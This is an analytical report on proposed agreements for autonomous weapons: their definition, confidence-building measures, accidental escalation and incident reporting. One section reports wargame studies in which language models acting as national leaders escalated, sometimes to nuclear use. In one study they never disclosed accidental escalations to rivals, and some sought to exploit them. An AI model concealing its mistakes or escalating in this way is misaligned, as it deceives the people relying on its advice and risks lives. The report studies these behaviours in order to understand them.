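# Agreements on autonomous weapons: incident reporting, de-escalation, auditing and limits on their spread

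## What the agreements would regulate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Many governments want a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but Russia and the United States are reluctant. In November 2026 the parties agreed to "open a path" towards an agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

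Other proposals would regulate autonomous weapons without banning them. States would report accidents involving these weapons, follow agreed rules when their uncrewed ships and aircraft meet other forces, test and audit what they build, and keep the weapons from spreading to armed groups and more states. Rival powers made comparable agreements about warships and aircraft during the Cold War without giving up either.

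### The working definition

The nearest thing to an agreed definition is paragraph 25 of a report that the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts texts on autonomous weapons, adopted on 4 September 2026. Its core goes back to earlier drafts. In the version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts described a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term in the group's mandate.)

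A few hours before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them in the paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. States had proposed defining the weapons by the purpose of their design or by their primary function, but the group did not adopt those proposals. The choice affects weapons already in service. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, quoted in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun designed to identify and fire at incoming missiles. On the chair's reading, such a gun would seem to fall under the definition even when a sailor approves every shot, because it can fire without approval.

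One of the two points in the definition that states argued over longest was the word "lethal". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, while most states feared it would exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. The compromise kept the word but added that a system capable of killing still falls under the definition when its user employs it in a way that kills nobody.

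The definition's other boundary depends on how much of the target selection a human has done beforehand. A weapon still falls within the definition if its operator gives it a set of possible targets or the characteristics of a target, but not if the operator picks a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the personnel planning the attack had identified themselves. So a missile is outside the definition when it is fired at one chosen tank, but inside it when it is sent to look for any tank in a valley.

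Ireland objected that this exception would allow problematic weapons. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate says that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels after launch. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to decide on each target, not just the group. The chair kept his wording and relied on the recorded explanation to narrow it. The definition also does not bind anyone yet, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the basis that paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves later understandings open.

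### How software moves a system from one class to another

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It homes in on radar emissions, and its operators do not choose which radar it hits. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a drone flown by a crew on the ground, who decide when to fire. A decision-support system has no weapon of its own. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the example of computer vision that points out notable objects to an operator but cannot act on them.

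These classes differ very little in hardware. Suppose an army fits image recognition to an armed, remotely piloted drone. At first the software draws a box around each vehicle it classes as military and the pilot decides whether to shoot, so the drone is a piloted drone with a decision aid. Then the manufacturer sends an update that allows the drone to attack a boxed vehicle by itself if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The airframe, camera and missile have not changed, but the drone is now an autonomous weapon, even if it never loses its link.

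*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that autonomy is mostly a matter of software and that observers will hardly be able to tell autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones. This would make it hard to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons that still permitted remotely piloted ones. It matters less for a rule on how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship, since that rule can cover both kinds of boat.

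### Prohibitions, restrictions and procedures

States can make three kinds of commitment about autonomous weapons. A prohibition bans a weapon or a way of using it. A restriction allows the weapon but limits where, when or against what states can use it. A procedure allows both the weapon and its uses but requires states to take certain steps before, during or after use, such as testing, notifying or investigating.

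The December 2025 draft contained prohibitions, restrictions and procedures. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. Its restrictions included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. The procedures included legal reviews, testing under realistic conditions, training for operators, and internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Because these mechanisms are internal, a state could investigate its own accident without telling its neighbours anything.

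Diplomats often speak of a "two-tier" approach, which covers the first two kinds: prohibit the autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and put limits and requirements on all others. The dispute is about how much goes into each tier. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for one addition to each. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship remains a military object between launch and impact, but a civilian bus, the paper's example, is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon already released may not detect that they have got off.

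The draft that went into the final session had neither provision, and the delegates then cut it further. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version affirms that human control and judgement are necessary but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those were the standards anyone would use to judge a test or reconstruct an accident. The group blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which suggests that great powers do not accept procedural rules just because they are not bans.

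### Four types of confidence-building measure

Many of these procedures belong to an older category that diplomats call confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of unintended war without limiting weapons themselves. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas describes them as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation. CNAS sorts them into four traditional types.

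- Exchanging information. States tell each other about exercises, forces or accidents. With autonomous weapons, this could mean sharing what investigators found after an uncrewed aircraft malfunctioned near a border.
- Exchanging observers or conducting inspections. Officers from one state watch another's exercises or visit its sites.
- Rules of the road. Commanders follow agreed conduct when their forces meet. CNAS proposes standard signals for uncrewed platforms and some means of indicating that the operators have lost control of one.
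- Restraints on operations and readiness. States keep certain forces out of certain places or at a lower state of alert. CNAS suggests exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems and an agreement not to put nuclear weapons on them.

The recommendations in CNAS's summary do not include inspections, probably because an inspector would learn little about a drone's software by examining the drone from the outside.

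States usually begin with whatever is easiest to agree on and add parties or harder subjects later. Most of these measures are political commitments, so governments can adopt them without ratifying a treaty, but can also break them. CNAS calls successful agreements of this kind rare. In one of its examples, India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their troops still killed one another there from 2020 onwards. They fought with fists and clubs, and CNAS thinks the limits on weapons near the border may have kept the death toll down. In another example, a Russian military aircraft interfered with a Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and collided with it, and the drone crashed. CNAS doubts that any such measure would have prevented this, because a rule of conduct helps only those who want to avoid a collision.

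### Why rivals might accept procedures and refuse a ban

Bangladesh's delegate told the experts in September 2026 that arms control is "rarely an act of goodwill" and that states limit a weapon when this serves their security better than keeping it. By that measure, autonomous weapons are a poor candidate for a ban. China and the United States both plan around uncrewed forces. In a war each would try to cut the other's communications, and a drone that needs its pilot is of little use without that link. CNAS therefore expects large-scale deployment at sea and in the air regardless of diplomacy, and thinks that states would probably abandon any self-imposed limits in a major war.

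CNAS calls this "inevitable", which may be too strong. An earlier CNAS paper (2022) notes that states have at times refrained from using certain weapons even at the height of total war. But it also takes criteria from the legal scholar Sean Watts for whether a weapon resists regulation. One of them is effectiveness, and a weapon that keeps working under jamming is effective.

Procedures require states to give up less, and the United States and China each have a reason to want them. CNAS describes the United States as a status quo power with little to gain from an unnecessary war, and says Chinese military doctrine emphasizes keeping "effective control" in a crisis. Neither government would want a malfunctioning drone to draw it into a conflict. States can also agree on procedures without settling their moral disagreements. A long-time supporter of a ban, writing in Communications of the ACM,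 concedes that some people regard certain uses of autonomous weapons as morally acceptable or even obligatory, which is not true of most weapons that states have banned.

Individuals on opposite sides of that argument have managed to write a joint programme. In October 2019 Ronald Arkin, Stuart Russell, Paul Scharre and several colleagues published a roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019). Arkin had argued for years that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Russell, a computer scientist who had worked on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, was a prominent advocate of a ban; Russell (2022) dates his involvement to an email of February 2013 in which Human Rights Watch asked him to support its new campaign. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and an analyst at CNAS, doubted that a general ban would hold. They made five recommendations:

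- a time-limited moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons against people, with possible exceptions for certain classes of weapon;
- guiding principles for human involvement in the use of force;
- protocols and technical means to reduce the risk of unintentional escalation;
- strategies to keep the weapons from criminals, terrorists and rogue states;
- research on technology that reduces harm to non-combatants and helps armed forces comply with the law.

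The roadmap's first item is a temporary prohibition on the autonomous targeting of people, which the Red Cross was still asking states to prohibit in 2026. The ban's supporters therefore did not give up their aim and settle for procedures. The roadmap is good evidence that a person's view of a ban need not decide their view of escalation protocols. It is much weaker evidence about the views of Washington, Beijing and Moscow, because it was written by private experts who answered to no government. The United States did call for a "non-binding code of conduct" in 2021, as Russell notes. But in September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

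### Whether procedures legitimize the weapons

Many campaigners distrust this approach. States that agree on signals for autonomous warships and forms for reporting their accidents are treating the weapons as a normal part of an arsenal, and the pressure to prohibit any of them may fade. A code of conduct for using a weapon is also unlikely to stigmatize it. Human Rights Watch (2020) argues that a binding treaty does create a stigma, which past experience shows can influence armed groups and states that never joined.

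The Geneva talks offer some support for campaigners' fear that confidence-building measures will replace efforts to secure a ban. In 2019 the CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Sauer notes in *Stepping back from the brink* that Germany later described them as a "politically binding regulation", while campaigners thought the results negligible. Türkiye accepted the 2026 text but said in the same statement that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. CNAS recommends confidence-building measures as a more productive focus than attempts at a ban.

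The reply is that weapons such as the Harpy are already in service, accidents can happen before a treaty is agreed, and a state can sign a reporting agreement this year and a prohibition later. Events since 2019 fit this fairly well. Germany, which had praised the guiding principles, was among 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate an instrument, though their statement left open whether it should be legally binding. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations on binding rules. Years of non-binding work evidently did not end demand for a treaty. However, most of the states that moved towards negotiations were not those with the most advanced weapons, and the objection is about the willingness of the states that have them.

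How much legitimacy a procedure gives autonomous weapons depends on which weapons it covers. A rule for encounters at sea gives them little, because it applies to remotely piloted vessels, which hardly anyone proposes to ban, and the autonomous weapons in that setting mostly attack ships and aircraft. An agreed testing standard for autonomous weapons that hunt people would give them a great deal, because a state could cite its compliance as proof that the weapon is acceptable. The Red Cross returned to that category in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), where it called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It published the call on 3 December, less than two weeks after the review conference ended.

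## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict starts or grows without any government having decided that it should. For this to happen, a weapon must attack something its government did not want attacked, and the other side must answer with force. Autonomous weapons could make unwanted attacks more frequent through faulty recognition, rules that do not fit the situation or rushed testing. They could also make a forceful response more likely, because they react quickly and other forces can tell little about what their owners intend. Governments may also send them to places where they would not risk a crew.

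CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) sets out most of these arguments. The arguments are based on the known weaknesses of machine learning and the habits of competing militaries, because there were hardly any cases to study in 2021.

### How a weapon could attack the wrong thing

Software that learns from examples is most reliable in situations that resemble those examples. Armed forces have few relevant recordings of crises, because crises are rare and opponents change their tactics. Suppose a navy trains an uncrewed boat's software on peacetime footage of warships and fishing vessels. In a crisis, its rival sends out fishing vessels with militia aboard, at night, in close formation and without lights. The training footage contains nothing like this, but the software will still assign each vessel to one of the classes it learned. CNAS compares such failures to those of self-driving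 cars, which can be safer than human drivers on some roads but then cause a fatal crash that a person would easily have avoided.

A human supervisor may not catch an autonomous weapon's mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear forces, describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the article cites the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example.

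A weapon can also start a fight while working as its designers intended. Commanders often give their forces broad instructions, such as CNAS's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". When a foreign coastguard vessel rams his ship, a captain can weigh the two parts of that order against each other, but an autonomous boat follows rules written before the voyage. A rule to return fire immediately may suit a war but not the first night of a ceasefire. A government that uses such a boat in a crisis therefore commits itself in advance to responses it might not choose at the time.

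Language models can now interpret broad guidance and discuss what it implies, so CNAS's claim that even the most advanced AI could not understand such guidance is out of date. It is still uncertain whether these models would show the judgement a government would want in a crisis, and whether a small weapon could carry one.

Careful testing would find some of these faults before a weapon entered service. But a government that expects its rival to soon field a new system has a reason to cut its own testing short, and a rival that sees this has the same reason. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and expects the pressure to be highest just before and during wars. Its example is Germany, which during the Second World War moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that did not mature before the war ended. The example shows that governments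 at war gamble on immature technology, though none of those weapons widened the war by accident. But commanders also want weapons that work, and according to the article on strategic stability, the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military.

### Illustration: rare errors over many encounters

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking in any one encounter with a foreign ship or aircraft. If the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a wrongful attack is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63%. A fleet with 27 encounters a day would have 10,000 in about a year.

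An error rate ten times lower, 1 in 100,000, would reduce the chance to just under 10%. Shortening the testing or sending the weapons out more often would raise it.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because every boat in a fleet may run the same software and meet the same unfamiliar conditions on the same night. If errors came in bursts of ten but were no more frequent on average, the chance of any wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters would drop to about 10%. But when a burst did occur, the fleet would make ten attacks at nearly the same time, and a foreign government would find it hard to believe they were a malfunction.

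### How one attack could lead to others

If the weapons on both sides return fire automatically, they can exchange many shots before any officer has understood the first one. Writers call this a "flash war", a term that also appears in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Human approval would slow the exchange, but a force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. CNAS therefore fears that rivals could each remove people from the decision even if both would prefer to keep them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could decide faster, "even if they're bad". Officers face the same pressure when a decision-support system makes recommendations faster than they can check them.

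Forces in a crisis also communicate by what they do, for instance when a ship turns away or holds its fire. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a situation. People will also have trouble interpreting what the machines do. A captain who sees an uncrewed boat swerve towards his ship cannot tell whether a government ordered the move, the software chose it or the steering failed, and he may fire if he assumes it was ordered.

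### Illustration: a chain of engagements

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each engagement triggers *r* further engagements on average. The first attack leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), for *r* below 1.

The expected total is two engagements at an *r* of 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. At an *r* of 1 or more, some chains would still end early by chance, but the expected total would grow without limit unless one side ran out of weapons or somebody intervened.

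A pause for human review lowers *r* because officers cancel some of the responses that the weapons would have made by themselves. If *r* is 1.2 and officers cancel half of the responses after checking what happened, *r* falls to 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5. Even much less careful officers would help, since cancelling more than one response in six brings *r* below 1.

One side can achieve part of this alone. Suppose country A introduces the pause and country B does not. Each engagement by A still triggers 1.2 by B, but each engagement by B now triggers only 0.6 by A. Each full round multiplies the number of engagements by 1.2 × 0.6, or 0.72, so the chain dies out. A wrongful attack by A would lead to about eight engagements in all. The calculation leaves out what A may lose while its officers are checking, and a military might refuse to pause for that reason unless its rival does too.

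In a real crisis, *r* would change. It would probably jump once people died, and could fall sharply if the two governments were talking to each other.

### Risking machines instead of crews

Leaders who can lose a machine instead of a pilot may accept more dangerous missions. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* tested this with a survey experiment in 2016. Half the respondents read about a territorial dispute involving drones, half read a version with crewed aircraft, and all answered three questions. These are the approval rates among a non-representative sample of 259 members of the US public, recruited online.

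| Proposed action | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft into disputed territory, with a 50% chance of losing it | 52% | 42% |
| Shoot down the other country's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next one the rival sends, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

So people were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft and much more willing to shoot at them, but far less willing to escalate after losing one. As a crude calculation, if the approval rates were probabilities, sending a drone into the territory would lead to a shootdown and then escalation about 17% of the time (0.72 × 0.23), compared with 29% for a crewed aircraft (0.45 × 0.64). Drones would therefore cause less escalation overall unless states sent them about 1.7 times as often or more. That is plausible, because drones are cheap and losing one kills no crew.

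The pattern was weaker outside the American public. Among 263 respondents in India, aircraft type made no statistically significant difference to the second or third answer. Across the samples, respondents who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate over a lost drone, which matters because officers will be giving the advice.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, put the third question to people with military experience. He randomly assigned 28 of them to seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, while none of the drone teams did, preferring measures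 such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

Only seven games were played, but the teams split completely by type of aircraft. If exactly three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the aircraft, the probability of this split would have been 1 in 35. Real events also fit this pattern. Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia ignored the loss of a drone to Turkey in October 2015, but launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey downed a Russian jet a month later. When Iran destroyed a $130 million Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump explained that there had been "nobody in the drone".

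This is reassuring about one kind of accident with autonomous weapons. If an uncrewed boat wrongly sinks another uncrewed boat, and people decide on the response, *r* is probably well below 1. But in Lin-Greenberg's games the drone was the target. If an autonomous weapon wrongly attacked a crewed ship, the other government would be in the position of the three teams that had lost four people. Officers also chose each response in his games, so the results don't show how an exchange would go if the drones could fire back on their own.

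### What wargames and language models did

In a RAND wargame, players commanded forces with different degrees of autonomy, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. This would be a risky way to communicate in a real crisis, because the other side could hardly see the change. RAND described its work as exploratory. A single game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen.

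Later experiments have often used large language models to stand in for advisers or leaders, so these results apply more directly to decision-support systems than to the software inside a weapon. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for simulated nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). There were eight nations, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear choices were rare outliers. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models, though the models in both studies are now obsolete.

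Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the simulation most relevant to accidents. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and disclosed the change only to that model.

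Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none told a rival that the step had been unintended. Some tried to exploit the accident, reasoning that the rival might now think them reckless. The rivals, who saw only the action, attributed it to aggressive intent or bad character. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear step short of all-out war, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

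This shows why a state might want an agreed way to report a malfunction. But the report has to be believable, and a government that attacked on purpose would also call the attack a malfunction. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the claim would be more credible if the state had disclosed the flaw beforehand.

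Payne's results are weak evidence of how often accidents would lead to war. His program produced 46 accidents, about one every seven turns, and they always made matters worse. No human players faced the same crises for comparison. The scenarios also put the models under heavy pressure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenarios that included it. No model made even a minor concession in any game. This may be because of how models are trained, or because they were competing for territory in a game that one side had to win.

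In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and gave each version to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. This design is less realistic than simulating an unfolding crisis but yields many more observations. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9%, and also the highest rate of recommending no escalation at all.

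When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. An officer who consulted such a system twice could get two different recommendations, and a few trial runs before deployment would reveal little about what it will advise later. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so results from a test that names one country do not carry over to another.

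### What simulations cannot show

None of these studies observed an autonomous weapon in a crisis. The human players knew that nobody would die, and Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and compressed timelines may make players bolder than they would be in reality. He adds that wargames can show that an action is plausible but cannot predict how a crisis will unfold. The language models had no staff to contradict them or superior to overrule them. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses or should use such models.

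RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* concludes that games in which models use nuclear weapons against each other offer limited insight into real escalation. *AI as Strategist*, also based on experiments with language models, reports that models aware of the danger could still escalate through moves and countermoves, but describes its evidence as anecdotal. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that researchers calibrate their AI players and repeat each game often enough for statistics. That would make the results more reliable but would not supply the figures missing from the two illustrations above. Nobody has published an error rate per encounter for a fielded autonomous weapon or measured *r* in a real confrontation, so the illustrations show which quantities matter but not how large the danger is.

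### Whether wars begin by accident

An essay published by CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, go further and quote the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote that no wars are accidental. On this view, a collision or a stray missile may give a government an excuse for a war it already wanted, but governments that want peace find a way to let the matter drop. Pottinger and Turpin also argue that worrying too much about accidents is dangerous, because steps that Washington takes to avoid provoking Beijing over Taiwan could make Xi Jinping more optimistic about what he would lose in a war.

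Blainey's argument is strongest on how wars start. In the same passage he says that the length and bloodiness of a war are often unintended, so he allows that a limited conflict can grow beyond what either government planned. An autonomous weapon that sank a neutral country's ship during a war could widen it even if no government wanted that.

A second objection is that machines may prevent some accidents. The article on strategic stability points out that tired, angry and badly trained people make deadly mistakes, and that software which recognizes a threat sooner could give leaders more time to think. It also argues that militaries probably would not hand over control of their most destructive weapons, since leaders dislike limiting their own options. It suggests that optimists and pessimists could each be right at different times, because the danger is greatest when a technology is new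 and its users trust it too much, and shrinks as they gain experience.

There is only weak evidence on either side of the question of whether autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. Shoker and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not appear to have caused more escalation than remotely piloted drones, but they also noted how hard it is to establish which drones were autonomous. The two armies were already fighting a full-scale war, in which one more strike changes little, so the war is weaker evidence about a tense encounter between two navies at peace. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that one report which expected automated systems to be escalatory lacked empirical cases to support the claim.

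The historical record also comes almost entirely from forces in which people decided both when to fire and whether to fire back. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, as Lin-Greenberg recounts, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft over Cuba without authorization from Moscow. This nearly triggered American strikes on the island's air defences, but President Kennedy held back and said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The fact that no war followed supports the sceptics, but it depended on Kennedy waiting, which an automatic system for returning fire would not have done.

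## Reporting and investigating incidents

An incident is an event in which a military AI system acts in a way its operators did not intend, or causes or nearly causes unlawful or unintended harm. Reporting covers noticing the event, preserving the data, investigating the cause, and changing the military's software, training or orders to prevent a repetition. During this process, the military may also tell another government, its allies or the public.

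Governments have different reasons for reporting incidents internally, to other states and to the public. A military benefits from its own units' reports because commanders want weapons that work, but the operator who files one may be blamed. Notifying another state can prevent retaliation, but it may also reveal a weapon's weaknesses to a possible enemy. A government usually gains least from telling the public, and often does so only after journalists, legislators or bereaved families press for it.

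### From detection to lesson

Suppose a navy's uncrewed patrol boat mistakes a foreign fishing vessel for a hostile craft and fires on it, wounding two of the crew. The navy may learn of this from the boat's transmissions or, if jamming has cut the link, from the other government or a video the fishermen post. A loitering munition that hits the wrong truck destroys itself in the strike and leaves even less evidence, so the people it harmed may know of the mistake before its operators do.

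The navy then has to decide whether the event is reportable. Shots at the wrong vessel clearly are, but near misses are harder to define. If the boat had aimed at the fishing vessel and a supervisor had cancelled the shot, nobody would have been hurt, but the software would have made the same mistake. A decision-support system may also produce many wrong recommendations a day that officers routinely reject, and a unit required to report each one would soon stop.

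A workable rule might require units to report to their own headquarters whenever a weapon fires, or prepares to fire, at something its operators did not mean it to attack. The government would notify another state only if the weapon hit that state's people, ships, aircraft or territory, or if that state's forces could have seen the near miss. Few governments would admit to a near miss that a rival had not noticed, and such an incident could not start a clash.

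States would have to agree on such terms beforehand. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* describes a precedent from cyber security. In 2013 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe decided to voluntarily share lists of their national terms, because they saw a risk of misunderstanding without agreed terminology.

To preserve the evidence, the unit should copy the weapon's log, its sensor recordings and the exact version of its software before anyone restarts or updates the weapon. In many countries the manufacturer will control part of this evidence. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, points out that most states will buy military AI instead of developing it, and that suppliers may keep remote access and control the updates. Even a well-meant update after an accident could overwrite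 the version that failed. Argüello advises buyers to settle, before they sign the contract, who reports an incident, who investigates it and who can suspend the system.

The investigators should come from outside both the unit and the office that bought the weapon. They need operators to speak freely so they can find the cause, but this conflicts with the need for statements that a court or disciplinary board can use to establish guilt. The US Air Force handles this by holding two inquiries after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and keeps its conclusions inside the military, while a separate board writes a public report without using the confidential statements.

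The first message to the other government has to go out long before either inquiry ends. For the patrol boat, the sequence might look like this, though the deadlines are only illustrative.

| Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The fishing vessel's government | Time, place, that the attack was unintended, and what the navy is doing to stop another |
| 1 day | Allies that operate the same boat | Suspected fault and temporary limits on use |
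| 1 month | The fishing vessel's government | What happened to its citizens, preliminary cause, offer of compensation |
| 1 year | The public | Cause in general terms and the changes made |

Argüello's own proposal is looser. States would set up points of contact and agree on procedures for communicating serious incidents, near misses and ambiguous events that another state could misread. Reporting would be voluntary. States would also agree on minimum expectations for "timely communication", but she suggests no deadlines.

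### The Geneva clause

States have come closest to a common rule in one sentence of the draft texts from Geneva. In the December 2025 version, the expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that states must ensure "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

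The clause was narrow. It covered incidents in the use of a weapon, so a test that went wrong would not count. The incident also had to involve a possible violation of the law of armed conflict, which would usually exclude near misses and shooting down an ally's aircraft by mistake.

Several delegations wanted the clause to go further when the experts discussed it on 2 September 2026. Ukraine, which was at war, said effective investigation was a customary duty that did not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction, according to the United Nations transcript. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". Utrecht University, speaking also for an Asian law institute, proposed adding a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon had functioned.

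In the revised draft he circulated the next morning, the chair instead cut the paragraph to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. That afternoon the British delegate noticed that the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action were gone, leaving the purpose of the internal mechanisms unstated. She suggested at least calling them mechanisms "for addressing incidents".

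Delegates then argued about the verb. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to", because it reserved "must" for existing legal obligations and did not think this was one. Russia wanted states to be merely "encouraged" to have such mechanisms, while Panama wanted to keep "must" for the sake of accountability. The chair was ready to propose the American wording but left the question open after Russia objected, according to the United Nations transcript.

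The shortened clause probably survived in the report that the group adopted on 4 September. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye read out a statement that cited several paragraphs by number. The United Nations transcript of the statement is consistent with the clause having become paragraph 45, just before the recommendations, but it does not show which verb the group chose. When the chair summarized the adopted elements for diplomats the following week, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but not incidents, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. Even the stronger wording of December 2025 did not require states to notify one another.

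Traceability would have made incidents easier to investigate, but it was among the standards that the group dropped from the final text, Human Rights Watch reported. The ICRC noted in August that the July draft required autonomous weapons to be traceable. The British delegate explained that, in technical terms, this meant being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's outputs. Israel objected that the standard was unclear, and the United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph. Pakistan replied that it did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. Without the requirement, a state may have a mechanism for dealing with incidents and still field a weapon that records too little for anyone to investigate them.

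### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

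The United States responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

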